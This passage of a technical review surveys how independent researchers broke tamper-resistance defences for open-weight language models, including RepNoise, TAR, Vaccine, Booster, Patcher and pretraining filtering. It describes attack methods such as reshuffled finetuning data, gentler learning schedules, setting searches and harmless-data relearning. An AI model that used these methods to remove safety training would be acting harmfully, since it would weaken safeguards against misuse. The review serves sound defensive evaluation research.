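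A more independent test uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones using a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Rosati and colleagues trained probes on 15,000 BeaverTails examples, half of them unsafe, and tested them on held-out examples. Probes on the undefended model were no more accurate after an attack, so finetuning seems to use what the model already represents about harm without adding to it. Probes on a RepNoise model were significantly less accurate than probes on the original, and an attack didn't restore their accuracy.

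But that RepNoise model was an earlier one trained with $\beta = 4$, whereas the main results use $\beta = 0.001$. When Rosati and colleagues repeated the test at 0.001, average probe accuracy was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.065$). In their search over settings, $\beta = 4$ gave a harmfulness of 0.65 after the strongest attack. RepNoise therefore resisted well at 0.001 and poorly at 4, even though probe accuracy dropped clearly only at 4.

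The RepNoise paper suggests that the ascent term may be important for removing information, since $\beta$ multiplies that term in the main formula. In the pseudocode, however, $\beta$ multiplies the noise term. If the code follows the pseudocode, the $\beta = 4$ model was trained with a much larger weight on the noise term, which would more naturally explain why its probes do worse.

### Removed, or only harder to read?

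Even a large fall in probe accuracy wouldn't show that the information was gone. Suppose a layer has two activations, each either $-1$ or $1$, and a text is harmful exactly when the two differ. No weighted sum of them separates harmful texts from harmless ones, so a linear probe does poorly. But their product is $-1$ for every harmful text and $1$ for every harmless one, and a later layer could learn to compute something equivalent.

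The noise term has a similar gap. Zero mutual information would require each text's activations to be noise that doesn't depend on the text. MMD, however, compares a whole batch of activations with a batch of noise samples, so it measures only whether the activations look like noise as a group. In the earlier example with activations at $-1$ and $1$, the MMD was zero even though the activation still revealed which of the two texts had produced it.

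Recent theory suggests that RepNoise could hardly remove information in the strict sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from prompts to a model's internal states. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) states the main result for models of this type, which is that different prompts produce different activations in the final layer for almost every setting of the weights. Ordinary training is very unlikely to land on one of the exceptional settings, and tests on large sets of prompts found no two with the same activations. If the activations identify the prompt, then $H(X \mid Z) = 0$ and $I(X;Z)$ is as high as it can be.

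The result concerns the final layer, whereas RepNoise acts on the output of each feedforward block, and that output could in principle lose information. But the model adds the output to a running total, which can carry information about the text past the block. Training can still change how easily later layers, or an attacker's finetuning, can use the information. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* also found that the distance between the activations of different prompts can shrink substantially as prompts get longer, so the difference may be present but very small.

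Probes that detect harm also give only weak evidence of whether a model still has the information an attacker needs, such as how to carry out a crime, because they test whether the model can tell harmful texts from harmless ones. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so a good defence should probably preserve that ability.

Relearning tests more directly whether RepNoise erased what the model knew about harmful subjects. The 100 HEx-PHI examples were enough to bring harmfulness back to 0.74 on questions that were not among them. If the knowledge had been erased, teaching it again should have taken far more data, so most of it was probably still in the weights.

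## What happened when other researchers varied, lengthened and searched over the attacks

Most of the evidence on RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster and TAR comes from the teams that built them. Since late 2024, other researchers have attacked these defences in ways available to anyone who has the weights. Some repeated the original attacks under slightly different conditions, some trained for longer, and some searched for the most damaging settings. The defences usually did much worse than in the original papers.

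### The same attacks with small changes

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the RepNoise and TAR models that the original teams had released. They attacked the models only by finetuning, because neither defence is claimed to resist other attacks. For RepNoise, they mostly stayed within the range of attacks it was supposed to withstand. For TAR, they chose the version that suppresses knowledge of biological weapons, because TAR's published gain on refusals was so small.

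Qi and colleagues argue that the published claims for RepNoise and TAR fail even under the conditions those claims cover. They accept that security claims can be limited, and give the example of the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Other tools or a longer attack may still open the safe, but the buyer knows what the rating covers.

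Qi and colleagues made the simplest change, shuffling the harmful examples and running each attack five times. The code behind the RepNoise results always used the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same score. At the middle and high learning rates, where Rosati and colleagues had reported harmfulness between 0.10 and 0.13, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one.

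Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers with the shuffling switched off, so the numbers were not mistakes. But each was only one result from a wide range of possible results, and an attacker can repeat the attack. If one attempt worked 30% of the time, at least one of five would work with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$.

TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues reran three attacks from the TAR paper five times each. According to that paper, two of them left accuracy on biosecurity questions near the 25% expected from guessing, and the third raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70%.

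The training program also affected the results. Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise team's program with a widely used public one, keeping the model, data and main settings the same. The attacks then succeeded more consistently and left the RepNoise model as harmful as ordinary Llama-2. The two programs differed only in details, such as which words counted towards the loss. A program written for one research project can accidentally weaken the attack, making the defence look stronger than it is.

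### Why some attacks on TAR failed

To find out why some attacks on TAR had failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during training. The loss jumped in the first few steps because the gradients were enormous. They suspect that these gradients moved the weights so far that the model broke. When they used a schedule with smaller first steps, the jump mostly disappeared and the attack recovered most of the suppressed knowledge every time.

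This is a little surprising, because Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar jump while developing TAR and changed their loss to remove it. The final version resists throughout the simulated attacks, but its resistance to real attacks still seems to depend heavily on the opening steps.

The TAR paper's summary of its tests also hid some failures. The version that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks and reported the average result. Twenty of the attacks were variations on finetuning with one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both of those broke the defence. The average therefore gave little weight to a method that any attacker would probably try.

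The final TAR paper reports 26 attacks on biosecurity knowledge, after which accuracy averaged 35.2%. It was 30% or lower after 18 of the attacks, 43% and 44% after two, and above 50% after the other six. The strongest attack brought it to 68%, which is a better measure of the risk than the average because an attacker would use the strongest attack.

### Knowledge that harmless data brought back

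Both defences aim to remove information, and Qi and colleagues tested whether they do. They reasoned that if a model no longer contains some knowledge, finetuning on data without that knowledge should not bring it back.

For RepNoise, the researchers used two sets of 100 examples with no harmful questions or answers. One set was of the identity-shift type, and the other was ordinary examples selected from Alpaca. Finetuning on either set restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. A hundred harmless examples can't have taught it how to commit crimes, so this is strong evidence that RepNoise had left the knowledge in place. It also counts against the RepNoise team's claim that the method protects models from accidental damage.

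They finetuned the TAR model on the biology texts that the TAR team had used to preserve its legitimate knowledge, and accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. This result is somewhat harder to interpret, because the questions test expert knowledge related to weapons rather than instructions for making them, and general biology texts might help a model answer some of them.

An earlier TAR model scored about 25% when the questions came in the benchmark's standard format. Without any finetuning, its score rose to more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format and took the answer from the model's whole reply. The TAR team had meanwhile found that biology texts had contaminated the data used to preserve the model's other abilities. It released a corrected model, v2, which did not show this increase.

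The corrected model also gave nonsense answers to many of the 100 harmless questions it was asked, such as "What is microbiology?" The next table compares both TAR models with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Perplexity measures how badly another language model, here the small model GPT-2, predicts a text, so garbled answers score high.

| Test | No defence | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
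| School mathematics (GSM8K, %) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval, %) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench, %) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI, %) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity of answers on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The TAR paper measured the loss of general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, where scores fell by about ten points. The damage is far greater on tasks where the model must write out an answer. Training the model to forget about weapons also made it more likely to answer other harmful requests.

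### How the developers responded

Neither team seems to have published a rebuttal. Qi and colleagues consulted both teams to confirm that they had implemented the methods correctly, and at the TAR team's request they reported results mainly for v2.

The final TAR paper is the closest thing to a reply to Qi and colleagues. Both teams presented their papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In the TAR preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the final version, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", cite the critique, and thank several of its authors for discussions. They concede that gaps remain, but expect that future work could easily close them.

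### RepNoise and TAR against very short attacks

Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, co-wrote the next study to test it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods, including RepNoise and TAR, to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or activations. Representation rerouting, which redirects the activations that harmful text produces, had the best overall balance between removing the knowledge and preserving other abilities.

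The first three columns of the table give percentage accuracy on the biosecurity questions. The last gives a conversation score out of ten, measured before any attack.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

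Tampering with the RepNoise model recovered nearly everything, although changing the prompt recovered almost nothing. The finetuning attacks used no more than 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

This test may be somewhat unfair to RepNoise. Che and colleagues trained each method on 1,600 examples of the material to be removed. Rosati and colleagues had used 10,000 pairs and found that RepNoise failed against most attacks when trained on only 1,000. RepNoise was also designed to prevent harmful answers, but this test required it to suppress a body of knowledge.

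The TAR paper includes another independent test of RepNoise, this time of whether it preserves a model's refusals. After five finetuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 74.5% of the time on average against a RepNoise model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. The two-point difference means little because the RepNoise model came from the Llama-2 family and the comparison model from Llama-3, but RepNoise didn't stop the attacks.

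TAR held up best in Che and colleagues' tests, where only one of nine finetuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the model could barely write fluently and scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, so Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable".

The result also seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who recovered most of the knowledge from the same kind of model. The length of the attacks probably explains the difference, since Qi and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps and Che and colleagues for 16. If TAR works mainly by disrupting the first few steps of training, it would resist very short attacks best.

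### Four designs with limited models of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker keeps training. They classify fifteen defences using four templates: one for Vaccine, one for Booster and TAR, one for RepNoise, and one for a family of self-destructing models.

| What the training protects against | Examples | Tested with longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Any perturbation up to a fixed size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
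| Use of harmful representations as they stand at release | RepNoise | None |
| A short simulated attack | Booster, TAR, *Antibody*, CTRAP | Booster, CTRAP |
| Harmful learning that leaves ordinary ability intact | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

VAA finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful finetuning and gives them extra weight during alignment. SAM-unlearning trains a model not to give unwanted answers and looks for a flat region of the loss, where the model should relearn them slowly.

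CTRAP, SDD and SEAM are designed to make an attack ruin the model. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful finetuning and trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed error word in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions, so that later harmful finetuning should damage its ability to follow instructions. SEAM makes the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses point in opposite directions, so that a step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

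These last designs also work only near the released weights, because a gradient that points in a helpful direction at release may no longer do so after a thousand steps.

### Three passes over the harmful data

Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six defences to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They finetuned the defended and undefended models with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new harmful prompts and its accuracy on 600 general questions.

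All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of finetuning than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average rise of 0.372. Most of the defences also did little to delay the increase. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, over about the same amount of data as for an undefended model.

The defences did worst on Llama-3.1, where they made little difference after three passes over the data at the highest learning rate. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

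Models that became more harmful did not always lose ability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its accuracy on general questions improved from 45.1% to 53.7%. The attack removed Vaccine's protection and also reversed some of the accuracy loss that Vaccine had apparently caused.

Other attacks succeeded but also made the models less accurate. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before dropping to 0.241, and accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly what guessing would achieve. That model would be of little use to an attacker, but the attacker could stop earlier. The peak in harmfulness shows that the last version isn't always the most dangerous.

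The one clear exception was Zephyr with VAA, whose harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, this model started out much weaker, scoring 42.5% on the general questions compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr, and it finished at 37.8% at the highest learning rate. StrongREJECT scores are higher for specific and convincing answers, so the model may appear safe partly because it cannot give them. VAA did not protect the other three models in this way, and a longer attack might defeat it on Zephyr too.

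This attack was much heavier than those Vaccine and Booster were designed to resist. Both were meant for finetuning services, where perhaps a tenth of the uploaded data is harmful. In the longest run in the Booster paper, the model saw about 5,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. Here each model saw 27,000, with no harmless data mixed in. The results therefore show that these defences don't protect a released model for long, but they are much weaker evidence about how useful the defences are to a service that limits training and checks uploads.

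Zloczower and colleagues also ran each attack with only one random seed and one harmful dataset. They chose settings for some of the defences using the same general questions on which they reported results. They had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove knowledge, to preserve refusals. These limits are unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs, but small differences between defences probably mean little.

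### Counting safety and ability together

Tracking a model throughout an attack raises the question of how to combine the two measurements. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, multiply them. If $S(t)$ is the model's error rate on biosecurity questions after $t$ steps of the attack and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on general tests, their measure is

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

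where $T$ is the length of the attack, and they report it on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that is safe but useless scores low, as does one that is capable but unsafe. A model with $S = 0.9$ and $C = 0.2$ throughout would score 0.18, while one with 0.6 for both would score 0.36. Multiplying at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe early in the attack and capable later on.

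They tested eleven models with attacks of 500 steps. TAR came last with 0.145, behind even the smallest undefended models, because its ability collapsed. The version of Llama-3 defended by latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations much as Vaccine does, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama-3.1 model. With only 100 questions per test, that gap is far too small to interpret, so the defence made no visible difference.

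TAR's average safety score was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25%. Most likely, the model often failed to give a valid answer, and the test counted this as safety. Low accuracy on a multiple-choice test can therefore mean that a model is broken, not that it is safe.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in their benchmark, TamperBench. It has nine attacks, including finetuning on harmless data, several kinds of finetuning on harmful data, and one attack that changes the model's activations but not its weights. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings, subject to their limit on how much ability the model could lose.

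Each of the 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Taking the best of 40 attempts probably inflates these scores slightly, since some settings will do well partly by luck, but an attacker can also try many settings and keep the best.

The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with built-in defences. One of them used CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. After finetuning on harmless data, its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, so it gave some protection against accidents. Under deliberate attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

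TAR, another of the five, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among them. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on lost ability is relative to each model's own starting point, so it doesn't penalise a defence for damage done before release.

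In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to Llama-3-8B, its instruction-trained version and Qwen3-8B, using the settings recommended in the original papers.

Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness under deliberate attack, on both Qwen3-8B and the instruction-trained Llama. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-trained Llama and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL seriously damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet their average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was still at least 0.70.

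Recommended settings may not suit a new model, especially for a method as sensitive as Booster, so Hossain and colleagues also searched over the defender's settings for Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned both against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data.

Tuning helped against that attack. With Booster, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 0.56 to 0.07, while the plain Llama model started at the same score and dropped only to 0.41. With TAR, it dropped from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-trained Llama. Models with the tuned defences also lost less ability in five of six cases. But when the researchers repeated the full-strength LoRA attack, every version scored at least 0.82. These defences may help somewhat against small amounts of harmful data, which Booster was built for, but tuning them for that situation did not enable them to withstand a determined attacker.

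Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests without added defences. Finetuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight versions. It is unknown whether the defences would work any better on models of that size.

An attacker may not need to finetune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success against models defended with TAR or SEAM to between 16% and 96% without finetuning.

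### Few of these attacks were adaptive

Few of these attacks were adaptive, in the sense of using knowledge of the particular defence. Shuffling the data or switching to a standard training program requires no such knowledge. Zloczower and colleagues used one recipe against all six defences and changed only the learning rate. The search in TamperBench comes closer to an adaptive attack because it finds different settings for each model, but it finds them by trial and error.

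Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR is the clearest example of an adaptive attack. They looked at how the defence disrupted training, worked out what would prevent the disruption, and tried it. They recommend testing every claim of robustness with attacks designed this way, and cite research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), where researchers have spent a decade breaking published defences with small changes to the attack.

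The failures are more serious because most of the attacks were not adaptive. One high score is enough to show that a defence can be broken, even if the attack was only ordinary finetuning with a different data order. Low scores, however many there are, can't prove that a defence is unbreakable. VAA's resistance on Zephyr is therefore still an open question, because nobody in these studies designed an attack for it.

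The common summary that most defences degrade under further training is accurate, but the degradation can be small. The longer-training study counted a run as degraded if harmfulness rose at all, so even a rise of 0.022 counted. The 72 runs also cover only 24 combinations of defence and model, all attacked with the same data, so they are not independent evidence.

The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the difference was at most 0.013, and for four of the seven defences in TamperBench it was at most 0.04 on two of the three models. These results show that, on several common models, the defences tested gave almost no protection against someone prepared to train for a few thousand steps or try a few dozen settings. They don't show that the defences are worthless against smaller attacks, or that no defence of this kind could last.

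Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper that found a similar gap across the field. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of finetuning steps, but in tests by other researchers, the best defence resisted several hundred.

### Defences that the tests left out

Coverage is uneven. The table shows which kinds of independent test each of the main defences has faced in these studies.

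| Defence | Small changes to the original attack | Very short attacks on removed knowledge | Three passes over harmful data | Search over 40 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | No | No | Yes | No |
| T-Vaccine | No | No | No | Yes |
| Booster | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| TAR | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RepNoise | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SEAL | No | No | No | No |
| Panacea | No | No | No | No |

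The longer-training study includes no defence that works on representations as RepNoise does, so its results may not apply to RepNoise. But there is little reason to expect RepNoise to do better, because Rosati and colleagues had already found that a second pass over the harmful data defeated it at the highest learning rate in their main tests.

The gap matters more for SEAL and Panacea. All of these studies assume an attacker who holds the weights, and such an attacker would not run either method. A fair test would fix the provider's procedure and let a customer who knows the filter or the correction choose what to upload. Other researchers have tried both methods on new models and datasets, but always with harmful data fixed in advance.

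Such a test would also have to limit the number of attempts, because a customer of a finetuning service pays for every run and usually can't choose most of the training settings.

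## Two attempts at longer-lasting protection

Two newer approaches respond to these failures. Patcher keeps TAR's idea of training against a simulated attack, but lengthens the attack from 64 steps to several hundred. Deep Ignorance filters the model's pretraining data so that an attacker has less dangerous knowledge to recover.

### Patcher: one long attack, reused many times

TAR is expensive because it simulates a new attack for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduced Patcher in June 2026, uses each simulated attack for many updates. Patcher repeats these steps 15 times:

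1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and finetune the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps, which gives $\theta_{\text{att}}$.
2. Compute the attack vector $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$, the total change that the attack made to the weights.
3. Return to $\theta$ and train on refusals for 1,000 steps, keeping $\delta$ fixed.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

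where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on safe answers to harmful questions. The first term is low only if the model still predicts refusals well after the attack. The second does the same for the model as released. The main experiments weight them equally, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

Suppose the simulated attack moves one weight from 2 to 1.4, so $\delta = -0.6$. If the next update changes the weight to 2.1, Patcher reuses this $\delta$ to estimate that an attack would now bring it to 1.5, instead of running the attack again. The procedure makes 15,000 updates but simulates only 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million attack steps.

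This works only if an old attack vector still resembles what a new attack would do. Patcher's developers support the idea with a bound on $\sigma$, the relative error in the gradient that Patcher follows:

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks. $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term. Reusing the attack vector adds an error proportional to $\eta^2$, which is small when the learning rate is small. But the first term grows with the length of the real attack even when the two lengths match, so the theoretical guarantee is weaker against a more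 persistent attacker. It also relies on both attacks using the same data and learning rate.

In the experiments, simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection, and most of the improvement had come by 300 steps. Reusing each vector for longer weakened the protection. Attacks succeeded on 11.0% of AdvBench's harmful requests when each vector was used for 500 updates, and on 18.2% when it was used for 1,000.

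### How Patcher fares when the attack changes

Most of the tests of Patcher used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model aligned for the study. The standard attack trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 21% of the time against Patcher, compared with 51% against ordinary refusal training, 55% against Booster, 64% against Vaccine and 88% against TAR. On the larger Llama-3-8B, Patcher reduced attack success from 77% to 46%, which is still far too high for a safe release.

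The size of the benefit depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The figures above rely on one language model, Qwen3-Max. When four other models judged the answers from the standard attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack's success rate was only 14–22% against ordinary refusal training and 10–17% against Patcher. Patcher's lead shrank from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6. A student's labels agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max's, but the Patcher paper reports no such check for the other judges. All five judges favoured Patcher, so it probably does help, but it is unclear by how much.

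The Patcher paper also tests attacks that someone who knew about the defence might choose. The table gives average attack success in per cent, again judged by Qwen3-Max.

| Change to the standard attack | Ordinary refusal training | Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| A different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
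| General instructions in place of mathematics | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| All harmful examples last | 44.5 | 30.8 |
| All harmful examples first | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| A short phase of unlearning refusals first | 21.3 | 28.1 |
| A loss that favours harmful answers over refusals | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| LoRA with the higher learning rate | 67.5 | 61.0 |

Changing the order of the data did little damage. The learning rate is the most obvious weakness, probably because every simulated attack used the same rate. At five times that rate, the Patcher model gave harmful answers to almost two thirds of the requests.

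Changing the attack's loss function removed most of Patcher's advantage. Patcher's simulated attacks only make harmful answers more likely, whereas the new losses also directly make refusals less likely. The Patcher paper suggests adding more learning rates, optimisers and losses to the simulation, which also helped TAR.

Patcher's lead over ordinary refusal training held when the attack ran for more steps on the same data, but narrowed as the dataset grew. The standard attack was also fairly light: it trained the model on 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with 27,000 in the tests by Zloczower and colleagues.

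Patcher appears to do little harm to the model's abilities, although the evidence is incomplete. After finetuning on general instructions, the Patcher model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for the model with ordinary refusal training. On school mathematics, it scored only 16.6% after finetuning with LoRA at the standard learning rate, compared with 29.6% after full finetuning. The ordinary model scored a similar 16.0% with LoRA, so Patcher may not be the cause, although the Patcher paper attributes the low score to making the model insensitive to small changes in its weights. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 sometimes made the model incoherent. These scores all come from models after finetuning, so they don't show whether the released model is worse at everyday tasks or refuses more harmless requests.

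Training took 2.25 hours with Patcher and 1.00 with ordinary refusal training. Running the attack and defence stages in parallel reduced Patcher's time to 1.55 hours but needed about twice as much memory. A search up to December 2026 found no independent test of Patcher.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering the original training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. They tested the models on the biosecurity questions used to evaluate TAR.

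The filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents cheaply, so it works in stages:

1. A language model reads research papers on the unwanted subjects and lists their technical terms.
2. A simple text search looks for these terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge.

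A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

With the strict filter, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is about chance. The second test is probably the better measure, because multiple-choice options often contain clues to the right answer. In the original set of biosecurity questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

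General ability hardly changed. The average score on four standard tests was 56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with the strict filter. It rose to 57.9% when the classifier restored some documents in the last phase of training. But these models were fairly weak, and even the unfiltered one had little biosecurity knowledge. A more capable model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

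O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by finetuning them on papers about the removed subjects for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They ran two attacks with LoRA and two that trained all the weights. The filtered models resisted the attacks for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of these safeguards was circuit breaking, the representation-rerouting method that Che and colleagues also tested.

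Holding out means the knowledge came back slowly. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the biosecurity dataset and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

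### Why missing knowledge takes longer to restore

A few finetuning examples can undo a model's refusals because the knowledge behind the harmful answers is already in the weights. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker needs text that contains them and has to train on that text until the model learns them. Training the model on one laboratory technique doesn't teach it others, so the attacker's work grows with the amount of missing knowledge.

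Finetuning on unrelated text distinguishes models that suppress knowledge from models whose training data was filtered to exclude it. When O'Brien and colleagues finetuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles contained none of the suppressed knowledge, but the filtered models' biosecurity scores did not change. RepNoise and TAR had failed a similar test by Qi and colleagues.

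Missing knowledge doesn't always take long to learn, however. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a very simple model. Its input $X$ is either 1 or $-1$, the correct answer is also $X$, and the model predicts $aX$. If its developer releases it with $a = 0$, it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss on the task is

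$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

with a gradient of $-1$ at $a = 0$. A single training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and every answer is then correct. The model contained none of the answers, but it was one step away from all of them. A language model that knows plenty of ordinary biology may likewise have a head start on the part that a filter removed.

### When the prompt supplies the information

A filtered model can still understand a subject when someone explains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker could therefore give the model a search tool or paste in documents, without any finetuning. The attacker would still have to find the information, and someone who can find it may not gain much from having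 a model repeat it.

Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the model's processing of text on the suppressed subject, wherever the text comes from. Models with both defences resisted questions that came with the abstract, and withstood some other attacks better than models with only one defence. But no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both finetuned the model and supplied the abstract.

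The same weakness could help a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive research for approved users only.

### Technical knowledge and harmful behaviour

Filtering suits subjects that depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model cannot easily work out the details of a specialised laboratory method from novels and news reports.

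Abuse, threats and fraud are different because they require little specialist knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter already has most of the abilities it needs to write a threatening one, and filtering out every example of anger or deception would also remove much of literature and history. Finetuning then only has to change how the model uses abilities it already has, as it does when it undoes a refusal.

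The evidence fits this distinction between knowledge and behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to finetune than unfiltered ones, and some were easier to manipulate with prompts. A model may need to have seen toxic language to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues offer the distinction as a hypothesis, since the studies also differed in their models and data.

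Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training for most of the requests in BeaverTails or HEx-PHI. It also requires the developer to choose the forbidden subjects before pretraining. Adding another subject later means retraining the model from scratch.

### Independent tests of filtering

The search found only one outside attack on the Deep Ignorance models themselves, by Rosati and colleagues. They used the fact that different sets of weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. Changing a model from one such set of weights to another is quick and needs no data.

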